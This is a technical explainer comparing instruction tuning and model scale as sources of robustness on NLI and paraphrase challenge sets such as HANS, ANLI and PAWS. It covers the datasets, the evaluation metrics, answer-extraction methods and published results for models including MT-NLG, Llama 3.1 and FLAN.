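# Instruction tuning versus model scale as sources of robustness on NLP challenge sets

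## What challenge sets measure and how base and tuned models are compared

In natural language processing (NLP), a challenge set is a test on which a known shortcut, or heuristic, gives wrong answers. The same shortcut gives right answers on ordinary test data, so a model can score well there without doing the intended task. The English challenge sets that matter most here date from 2018 and 2019, when the strongest systems were models such as Google's BERT, which developers trained separately for each task.

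Since then, language models have grown from hundreds of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to hundreds of billions. Developers now also usually put them through instruction tuning, a further round of training on many tasks written as plain-language instructions with answers. In this literature, robustness mostly means staying accurate on a challenge set and giving the same answer when only something irrelevant about the question changes. Instruction tuning might improve robustness in a way that size alone does not, or it might just make a model depend on the wording and format of its instructions. To tell these apart, experimenters have to consider what the tests contain, what went into the tuning, and how they get an answer from the model.

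### Natural language inference and three challenge sets

Most of the tests use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it could be true or false given the premise.

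Those sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to about 2,500 crowd workers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one new sentence for each label. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 sentence pairs. Other researchers later used much the same method on many genres of text to make MNLI.

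People who write sentences for a dataset leave patterns in it. For example, the word "not" appears often in contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" wherever the word occurs. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined a sample of errors by a leading MNLI model of the time. They attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap (the model answered "entailment" when the sentences shared many words, or "neutral" when they shared few) and 13% to negation words.

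*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test of whether models treat word overlap as proof of entailment. A model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so it wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors." HANS also targets two narrower versions of this heuristic. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, but "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced." Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, but "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept."

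Training on MNLI encourages these habits. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in the training data that fit the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it.

HANS contains 30,000 items generated from sentence patterns, half of them entailments. Each of the three heuristics it tests has five patterns where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 items per pattern. The vocabulary was chosen so that nearly any noun is a plausible subject or object for any verb, so a model can't rely on knowing, for example, that books do not read students. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences. An answer of either "contradiction" or "neutral" counts as non-entailment.

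All four models in the 2019 experiments, including BERT, were trained on MNLI and did well on its test set. On HANS, they got nearly all the entailment items right but, in most cases, fewer than 10% of the non-entailment items, where chance is 50%. Accuracy varied considerably by sentence pattern. BERT scored 39% on one pattern with conjunctions ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor") and 0% on simple swaps of subject and object.

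HANS only tests shortcuts that its designers thought of, whereas *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) doesn't start from a list of shortcuts. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to fool a live model. A worker received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label, and immediately saw the model's probabilities. If the model got it right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model got it wrong, two other people checked the label and a third broke ties. Only errors that survived this check went into the test set. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. Workers faced a large BERT model in round one and a group of RoBERTa models (a stronger successor to BERT) in rounds two and three.

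One passage from round two explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, by contrast with ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." That is a contradiction, and the model answered "entailment". The sentence takes nearly all its content words from the passage, so overlap is the likely culprit, though nobody designed the item around it. (One of the three checkers chose "neutral", which gives an idea of how much noise there is in the labels.)

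The round-one BERT scores exactly 0% on the round-one test set, compared with 33% for guessing, because the set consists of its own errors. This score partly reflects how the workers chose the items. An ANLI score is easier to interpret for a later model that took no part in the collection, although the items still over-represent the weaknesses of BERT and related models.

PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, tests a related task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The ordinary data for this task are the Quora Question Pairs, about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain the same words in a different order, and 80% of those have the same meaning. The rule "same words, same meaning" therefore usually works on Quora, but it fails on the PAWS pair "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person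 become bad?"

To make such pairs in bulk, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) wrote a program for *PAWS* that swaps words of the same grammatical type and keeps the most natural-sounding result. Swapping usually changes the meaning, so they also translated sentences into German and back to make pairs that keep it. Five people judged each pair, and only pairs on which at least four agreed were kept. A BERT model trained on the Quora data scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Around 31% of those PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, so BERT did about as well as a program that always answers "paraphrase". Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its PAWS score to 85%. A high PAWS score can therefore mean that a model is sensitive to word order in general, or that it was trained on PAWS.

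### Base models and three kinds of instruction data

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation, which may be an answer or more questions. To test it, an experimenter places each item into a template, a fixed wording and layout such as "If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?" The prompt can also include a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). A tuned model is a base model that has gone through instruction tuning, and the two form a checkpoint pair.

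The oldest way to build instruction data is to reuse existing NLP datasets. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by task type and wrote ten templates for each dataset by hand. They used the collection to tune LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and named the result FLAN. To test FLAN on NLI, they left all NLI and paraphrase datasets out of the tuning. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used a similar method with prompts that 36 volunteers contributed. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and named the result T0.

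Another way to get instruction data is to have a model write it. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, gave samples of them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and had it generate 52,000 more for under $500. They then trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on the collection. Since text-davinci-003 had already been tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca learned partly by imitating another tuned model, including its tendency to give short answers.

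The third recipe, used for InstructGPT, is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, and trained GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the tuned model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. InstructGPT therefore used free-form demonstrations and human preferences, neither of which FLAN or T0 used.

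The term "instruction tuning" covers several training recipes, and a result from one need not hold for another. One difference is the tasks they use. Many of the training examples for FLAN and T0 ask for one label from a short list, as challenge sets do. In one of InstructGPT's datasets, only 3.5% of the prompts were classification, and nearly half asked for free text. T0's training mixture also includes one challenge set, PAWS, but leaves out another, ANLI, so only the ANLI score shows how T0 performs on a dataset it hasn't seen.

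Ouyang and colleagues also compared the recipes by tuning GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. In 73% of comparisons, their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a baseline trained only on demonstrations. They preferred the FLAN and T0 versions to the same baseline in 30% and 27% of comparisons. These percentages measure how well people liked the answers to customers' prompts, not how accurate the answers were. The preference training made GPT-3 worse on several public NLP datasets, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, until the team mixed some ordinary text prediction back into the training. Neither user preference nor accuracy on these benchmarks necessarily predicts performance on HANS.

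### Measures

Accuracy on its own is a poor guide on a challenge set, so most studies split it by the correct label. For a label $y$,

$$A_y = \frac{\text{items with correct label } y \text{ that the model labels } y}{\text{items with correct label } y}.$$

On HANS the informative half is non-entailment accuracy, the score on items where the heuristic wrongly gives "entailment".

The gap is accuracy on ordinary data minus accuracy on challenge data, $G = A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{challenge}}$. It is easiest to interpret when the two tests contain the same items. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MNLI development set, which cannot change the right label. Their best model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, a gap of 34.7 points that only the added phrase could have caused. The gap between MNLI and HANS is harder to interpret because the sentences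 and the number of labels differ too.

In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) pooled many models, plotted their challenge scores against their ordinary scores, and fitted a straight line through the origin. They used the slope as a measure of robustness. A slope of 1 means that models do equally well on both, and a slope of 0 means that none of the ordinary performance carries over. They point out that a challenge set that is simply harder also lowers the slope.

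Spread measures dependence on the prompt. In the definition that Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, give, a model answers the same dataset $D$ under $n$ equivalent prompt formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A(p_i, D) - \min_i A(p_i, D).$$

Adding formats can only widen this spread, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from the same number of formats. The T0 paper also reports a "spread", but there the word means the interquartile range, the distance between the upper and lower quartiles of the scores, which ignores the best and worst prompts.

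A model can have no spread at all and still change its mind on many items, if it gains as many right answers as it loses. Consistency catches this. It compares two runs item by item, and the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k,$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the runs agree, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of items to which each run gives label $k$. The term $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Say a model answers "entailment" on 60 of 100 items under each of two templates, and the two runs agree on 80 items. Then $p_e = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, and $\kappa = 0.28/0.48 \approx 0.58$.

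Weber and colleagues compute kappa only on items that at least one of the two runs got right, to make it depend less on accuracy. On those items, the runs can agree only if both are right, so giving the same wrong answer in both runs does not count as agreement.

The three hypothetical models below show why no single number is enough. Each is tested on HANS twice, with a different template each time, and uses only the dataset's two labels.

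| Imaginary model | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Average | Agreement between runs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | undefined (0/0) |
| Always answers "non-entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | undefined (0/0) |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 50% | about 0 |

A model that always answers "entailment" is perfectly consistent in the sense that its answers always agree, and its spread is zero. The gap $G$ doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model would score 33% on an ordinary NLI test with three equally common labels and 50% on HANS, which makes $G$ minus 17 points. Both this model and one that follows the overlap heuristic score 100% on HANS's entailment examples and 0% on the others, so only the second model's good score on ordinary data distinguishes them.

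The second row matters more for checkpoint pairs. If tuning only makes a model less likely to answer "entailment", its accuracy on non-entailment examples rises, and the tuned model will look more robust in a paper that reports only that accuracy.

### Two ways to read an answer

Experimenters get a label from a language model in one of two ways. They can choose the allowed label that the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid \text{prompt})$, where $C$ is the set of allowed labels. Or they can have the model generate text and look for a label in it.

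Ranking the candidate answers always yields a valid answer. This helps base models, because even one that would ramble when generating text still scores either "yes" or "no" higher than the other. When an experimenter parses generated text instead, rambling counts as an error, and the tuned model gains from having learned to answer in the expected form. It is debatable whether that gain is robustness.

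Ranking also has faults. Wei and colleagues note that a model may divide its probability among many ways of saying "yes", so that "no" ranks first. They therefore listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt and used this format throughout FLAN's tuning.

A common shortcut is to label the options A, B and C and look only at the probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. But a chat-style reply may open with "My answer is" or a refusal, so the letter ranked highest at the first position may not be the one the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token readings badly misrepresent what tuned models write and are more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers. In follow-up experiments, *Look at the Text* (2024) found the written answers more robust than the first-token ones, except for one model, Mistral, where the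 two mostly matched. These results don't show a problem with ranking whole answers, as Webson and colleagues did with T0. But a study that uses first tokens may well find a tuned model brittle because of how its answers were measured.

The choice also affects spread. Sclar and colleagues ranked labels in their main experiments, and the spreads were even larger when they checked the beginning of the generated text instead.

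### What a fair comparison needs

The base and tuned models should share their pretraining. T0 and its own base model differ only in tuning, so comparing them isolates its effect. T0 and GPT-3, a comparison that drew more attention in 2021, also differ in architecture, pretraining text and size (by a factor of 16). Tests of scale need matched pretraining too. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so differences in their scores point to size.

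The base and tuned models should also answer the same items, but it is less clear whether they should see the same prompts. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN natural instructions and gave its base model the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, reasoning that instructions do not suit an untuned model. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the prompt. Webson and colleagues used identical prompts for T0 and its base model, which removes that problem but probably handicaps the base model, since the prompts were written as instructions. Adding solved examples to the prompt helps. Madaan and colleagues found that base models did poorly on most NLI tests with no examples and much better with one, which suggests that models often fail zero-shot because they have not worked out what the task is.

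Comparing models with a single template is not enough, because the researcher's choice of template may unintentionally determine which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters across 53 tasks. When one model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. They also found that formats that work well for one model often don't work well for another.

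Finally, a fair comparison requires knowing what was in the tuning data. A PAWS score means little unless readers can check whether the tuned model was trained on PAWS, and the same applies to any other test set that may have been included in a tuning mixture. Outsiders can check this for FLAN, T0 and Alpaca using published information. OpenAI did not publish enough to check its commercial models, and it did not disclose which of them correspond to the models in its papers, so even matching a tuned model to its base model is partly guesswork.

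## What larger base models gained on challenge sets

To measure the effect of size without instruction tuning, researchers can prompt a base model as it is or fine-tune it first. Fine-tuning here means training the model further on labelled examples of a single task, such as MNLI. Larger models did better on most challenge sets under both methods, though the gains were uneven. On some tests, changing the pretraining or the training data mattered as much as a large change in size.

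### A 530-billion-parameter model on HANS

Microsoft and NVIDIA built Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), a base model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) turned HANS items into questions answered "True" or "False" and took whichever answer the model gave the higher probability. They compared it with GPT-2, an older OpenAI base model with 1.5 billion parameters.

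With no solved examples in the prompt, MT-NLG did no better than GPT-2 despite being 350 times larger. It scored 51.6% and GPT-2 scored 54.8%, where guessing gives 50%. MT-NLG rose to 60.0% with one example and 73.2% with a few, while GPT-2 stayed near 50% however many examples it got.

Some of that improvement had little to do with grammar. Without examples, MT-NLG put only 70% of its probability on "True" and "False" together. Two examples raised this to 100% and reduced the model's strong preference for one of the two labels. The examples' labels also affected accuracy, which was 70.2% with a normal two-example prompt and 73% when both examples were entailments. Smith and colleagues reached 78.6% by adding examples and moving the threshold between the two answers, so the model's probabilities held more information about the sentences than its unadjusted answers did.

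All the prompt examples came from HANS's own training items, never from an ordinary dataset such as MNLI. In the main setup, the team excluded examples that shared a sentence pattern with the test item, and most versions of the model were most accurate with two examples. When the team lifted this restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples, presumably because more prompts contained the test item's pattern. Even the restricted prompts show the model what HANS sentences look like. In 2019, BERT was trained on MNLI and tested on HANS without any HANS examples, so its scores are not comparable with MT-NLG's 73%.

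Smith and colleagues also tested copies of MT-NLG saved at different points in pretraining. Accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining text, and the copy trained on 270 billion tokens could use additional examples even when their patterns differed from the test item's. This is better evidence than the comparison with GPT-2 because the copies are the same size and were trained on text from the same source.

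For this copy, the paper gives accuracy on each of the 30 HANS patterns, with 32 examples in the prompt and a correction for label preference. Averaging over the five patterns in each group gives:

| Heuristic | Entailment items | Non-entailment items |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% |

Non-entailment accuracy comes to 76% overall. On simple swaps of subject and object, where BERT had scored 0%, MT-NLG scored 97.5%.

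However, the 98% is less impressive than it looks. MT-NLG got 99% of the conjunction items right when the correct answer was non-entailment, but only 46% when it was entailment, as in "The secretary and the lawyers called the president", which entails "The secretary called the president". A model that understood "and" would do well on both kinds of item, so MT-NLG probably just tended to answer "non-entailment" on these sentences.

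The subsequence results look more like what the old heuristic would produce. MT-NLG scored 26% on items such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not entail "The managers heard the secretary". Smith and colleagues point out that such sentences also mislead human readers.

ANLI scores rose much less. On round two, MT-NLG scored 36.6% with no examples and 39.7% with one, and further examples did not help. GPT-3 had stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing.

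### Size and amount of text in later base models

By 2024 the best base models scored well above these results. Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, the three Llama 3.1 models and three from Mistral, by having each choose among lettered answers. In both families the larger models did better on HANS and ANLI. Most of the benefit of solved examples came from the first three or four, and it levelled off at around ten. The best models scored 80 to 90% on some of the study's five NLI tests. On round three of ANLI, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none of the six scored above 70%.

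The same team pretrained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens each, and tested them during training with four examples in the prompt. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed the fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The smaller one never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. But the released Llama 3.1 model of the same size does better, so Madaan and colleagues concluded that a model this small improves late in pretraining. The apparent effect of size therefore depends on how long the models have trained, and the 8-billion-parameter model that seems incapable of the task at 2 trillion tokens may only be slow to learn it.

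The amount of training text might help explain MT-NLG's poor performance on ANLI. Despite its size, MT-NLG was trained on only about as much text as the 70-billion-parameter model had been when its ANLI score began to change. This is a guess, because the two models' training data also differed in other ways.

Scores also fluctuated during training. Madaan and colleagues computed a rank correlation between training progress and accuracy, which would be 1 if accuracy rose at every measurement. On HANS, it was 0.32 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger, so a difference between two neighbouring checkpoints can easily be noise.

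Contamination does not seem to explain the gains. Madaan and colleagues looked for eight-token runs shared between the test items and their pretraining text. They found almost none for HANS. Nearly every ANLI item had some overlap, but probably only because its passages come from public sources, and the overlap did not appear to raise scores. That comparison is weak because so few ANLI items had no overlap, and it covers only the two models that the team trained itself.

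Ordinary NLI data had become a poor measure of the largest models. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the 405-billion-parameter model's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. One MNLI example pairs the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" with the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." Of 100 people asked, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. If disputed labels limit the score on ordinary data, the gap between ordinary and challenge data can shrink simply because the challenge score still has room to rise.

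*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested a different kind of robustness, using text split into unusual tokens with the words themselves unchanged. It compared models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one set of results, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 14.65% to 10.84% as the models grew, and most of the overall benefit came between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest model often failed to follow the instructions on multiple-choice questions, which made its robustness scores close to arbitrary. Because the experiment depends on following instructions, it is only indirect evidence about base models.

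### Fine-tuning on a single task

Fine-tuned models can learn shortcuts from their training data, as BERT did with MNLI. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger models still rely on these shortcuts. They reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test sets. They then fine-tuned 19 models from five families, ranging from a 60-million-parameter T5 to Meta's 13-billion-parameter OPT.

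The researchers considered a pairing no longer useful for studying robustness if at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points on the other test set. Fourteen pairings, about one in seven, met that standard. No reading comprehension pairings met it, and almost none of those for paraphrase and fact-checking did.

Gupta and colleagues also report the best score on each challenge set among models that scored at least 85% on ordinary data. A negative gap means the model did better on the challenge set than on ordinary data.

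| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 21.9 |
| ANLI, round one | 66.0% | 26.1 |
| ANLI, round two | 53.5% | 38.6 |
| ANLI, round three | 49.6% | 42.5 |
| PAWS, Quora questions | 50.9% | 42.2 |

The PAWS score is worse than it seems, because a program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would get around 69%.

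Lexical overlap is the one clear success, and it did not take a large model. DeBERTa-v3-Base, a Microsoft model with 184 million parameters, scored 98.5% on that part of HANS after training on MNLI. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on SNLI scored 98.9%. The improvement most likely came from better pretraining.

The model with the smallest gap is not necessarily the best choice. Among models trained on MNLI, the 125-million-parameter OPT had the smallest gap on the subsequence part of HANS, scoring 74.4% on MNLI and 56.1% on the HANS items. Its gap was small because its MNLI score was low to begin with.

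Changing the training data also helped. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, an NLI dataset that people and a language model wrote together, emphasizing harder examples. By their standard, this model had no serious gap on any part of HANS. Its ordinary accuracy was only 78.3%, which left less room for a gap, but the same model trained on older NLI data had failed on parts of HANS.

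A CheckList is a collection of small tests, each for one basic skill. Some tests consist of simple questions, and others use items edited in ways that should either preserve the answer or change it. Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on models they had fine-tuned to spot duplicate Quora questions. All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but their CheckList accuracy went as low as 51%. Every model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests, and on seven tests no model scored above 60%.

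Accuracy on the CheckLists improved with model size, but irregularly. Within each family the gains leveled off well below 100% accuracy, and on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next. The smallest model in each family already passed many of the tests that the family passed easily.

Of the five families, only T5 was pretrained on a mixture of supervised tasks as well as plain text. Its two largest models did better on the CheckLists than its smaller ones, and newer models did not outperform the largest. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and TÜLU-2-13B, an instruction-tuned model made from it, on the same Quora data, and neither did better than the 11-billion-parameter T5. But DeBERTa, which had no multitask pretraining, did practically as well as T5 on the overlap part of HANS. T5 also has a different architecture from OPT and LLaMA, so its CheckList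 results can't show that the supervised tasks were the cause.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Flan-T5-11B, an instruction-tuned model, on contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items with different right answers, and counted how often it got a whole group right. They prompted the model rather than fine-tuning it, though its instruction data had included the training sets of all but one of the tasks. It got far fewer whole groups right than its accuracy on the original items would suggest, and asking it to reason step by step did not help on any dataset. It did much better than models from 2020 on some datasets, but on others, including the reading tests BoolQ and DROP, it improved on the original items without a matching improvement on whole groups. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of tuning, but it shows that the two together were not enough for robustness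 at 11 billion parameters.

### What fine-tuning does to stronger models

A large model that fails after fine-tuning may have been more robust beforehand. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, using commercial models that had already been tuned before the study. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with few-shot prompts, then again after fine-tuning them on 10,000 SNLI items. The challenge sets included WANLI and all three rounds of ANLI.

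| Model | SNLI, before and after | Challenge average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0%, 92.5% | 64.8%, 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.4%, 92.6% | 76.9%, 65.9% |

Fine-tuning made both models better at SNLI and worse at the harder tests. The researchers counted a dataset as a challenge if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it after fine-tuning, which could exaggerate GPT-4o-mini's drop. This selection rule can't so easily explain Gemini's drop, which was twice as large.

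Even after the drop, the commercial models were well ahead of older ones. DeBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI, did slightly better than the commercial models on SNLI but averaged 48.4% on the challenge collection. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI*, an earlier version of the same paper, found that more fine-tuning data raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI without making it more robust. Replacing up to 15% of the training items (5% for each of the three labels) with ones on which the model's predictions were uncertain added about 1.5 points on the challenge collection.

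So the low ANLI scores in Gupta and colleagues' table may partly reflect the training sets. The scores measure a model's behavior after training on MNLI or SNLI, and a larger model could have abilities that this training suppresses.

### Whether a gain on one challenge set carries over to another

If robustness were a single ability that grew with size, a model that improved on HANS should also improve on ANLI and PAWS. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with OPT and with OLMo 2, an openly documented family from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned each model on between 32 and 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI. They also removed all neutral items, so that every test has two labels and guessing gives 50%. These are the averages of three runs with 128 MNLI examples:

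| Model | MNLI | HANS | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6% | 51.7% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.7% | 55.5% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| OPT 13B | 87.3% | 57.0% | 52.3% | 48.5% |
| OPT 30B | 89.0% | 59.3% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.1% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 59.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 61.2% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87.4% | 61.5% | 68.3% | 66.9% |

From the smallest OPT to the largest, HANS accuracy rose by 7.6 points while ANLI and PAWS rose by about 2.5 each, and PAWS never reached 50%. From the smallest OLMo 2 to the largest, all three rose by between 8 and 13 points. The HANS gains are nearly the same in the two families, so they would have been a bad guide to the other two columns. (The runs varied a lot. For the largest OPT on HANS, the standard deviation was 6.2 points.)

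Tables like this one mix robustness with general competence, because a model that is better at MNLI will tend to be better at everything else. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy repeatedly during each fine-tuning run. For each test set $d$ they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts accuracy on $d$ from ordinary accuracy at the same step $t$, and kept what was left over:

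$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{ordinary}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}).$$

Here $s_t^d$ is accuracy on $d$ at step $t$. A positive $\rho$ for HANS and PAWS means that when the model did better on HANS than its MNLI score predicted, it tended to do better on PAWS too.

The correlations between test sets followed no stable pattern. The same two sets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another, and the correlations did not grow stronger with model size. Each was measured over the course of training one model, so they don't directly show whether a model that is robust on one set will be robust on another. Still, they don't support the idea that HANS, ANLI and PAWS all measure a general robustness.

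Other results are just as uneven. With a few examples, MT-NLG gained more than 20 points on HANS but 3 points on ANLI. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned Gemini beat DeBERTa-large by 24 points on round three of ANLI but by only 1 point on WANLI. On some negation tests, larger base models did worse than smaller ones.

### What a scaling curve leaves open

Developers rarely change only the number of parameters, so a curve of accuracy against parameters does not by itself show that the added parameters raised accuracy. MT-NLG had 350 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but it also had different pretraining text. Newer models, whatever their size, tend to have more and better-filtered text than older ones.

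In Boglioni and colleagues' table, the largest OPT and OLMo 2 models are about the same size, with 30 and 32 billion parameters, and OPT scores slightly higher on MNLI. But OLMo 2 leads by 15 points on ANLI and 18 on PAWS, which is more than either family gained on those tests from its smallest model to its largest. Something about OLMo 2's training must explain the difference. It could be better text, more text, or contamination. The researchers looked for signs that the models had seen the test sets, but in most cases the checks were inconclusive.

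Even within a family, the larger model does not always do better. OLMo 2 13B did worse than the 7B version on all three challenge sets, but it also scored 14 points lower on MNLI, so it may have learned less from 128 examples.

The three Llama 3.1 models are the best evidence here for an effect of size itself, because they were trained on equal amounts of text. But each token takes roughly fifty times as much computation for the 405-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter one. Small models seem to improve late in training, so some of the larger model's lead might disappear if a developer used the same amount of computation to train the small one for longer.

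## Zero-shot comparisons on tasks kept out of instruction tuning

A tuned model may do well on NLI because its tuning data included NLI. To rule this out, developers can exclude every dataset of the tested type from tuning and then compare the tuned model with its base model. The FLAN and T0 teams did this in 2021, and Meta did it in 2022 with OPT-IML, a tuned version of its OPT models. In all three cases, the largest tuned models beat their base models on ANLI. It is harder to tell how much of that gain is robustness, because some of the base models were barely performing the task.

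### FLAN and its base model

To test FLAN on one of its twelve clusters of datasets, Wei and colleagues tuned a new copy of the 137-billion-parameter base model, LaMDA-PT, on the other clusters, so "FLAN" refers to a set of models. For the NLI test, they also left paraphrase data out of the tuning, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one follows from the other. For the same reason, they left NLI data out of the tuning for the PAWS test. This rule is stricter than the one in some earlier work, which counted a task as unseen as long as that particular dataset was left out of the tuning data.

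The table below gives accuracy in percent. FLAN's scores are averages over up to ten templates. WinoGrande is a challenge set that tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." Its makers filtered out items that a model could answer from word associations.

| Test | Guessing | Base, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
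|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round one | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 44.2 |
| ANLI, round two | 33.3 | 39.9 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| ANLI, round three | 33.3 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| MNLI (matched) | 33.3 | 35.7 | 51.1 | 43.7 | 60.8 |
| SNLI | 33.3 | 33.3 | 43.0 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 72.3 |

"Matched" MNLI covers the same genres of text as MNLI's training data. Scores on the other genres were almost identical.

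With no examples in the prompt, tuning added between 4 and 8 points on ANLI. FLAN also did better than GPT-3, a larger base model, which scored 34.0% on round two and 40.2% on round three even with 50 examples. FLAN beat a BERT model trained for the task on round three, where BERT scored 43.5%, but was almost ten points behind BERT on round one.

On PAWS, where guessing gives 50%, few-shot accuracy rose from 53.5% to 66.2%. FLAN scored 61.5% with no examples. These items come from the Wikipedia half of PAWS, so the scores are not comparable with those for the Quora half. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained for the task scored 91.9%, so FLAN had learned only part of what the test requires.

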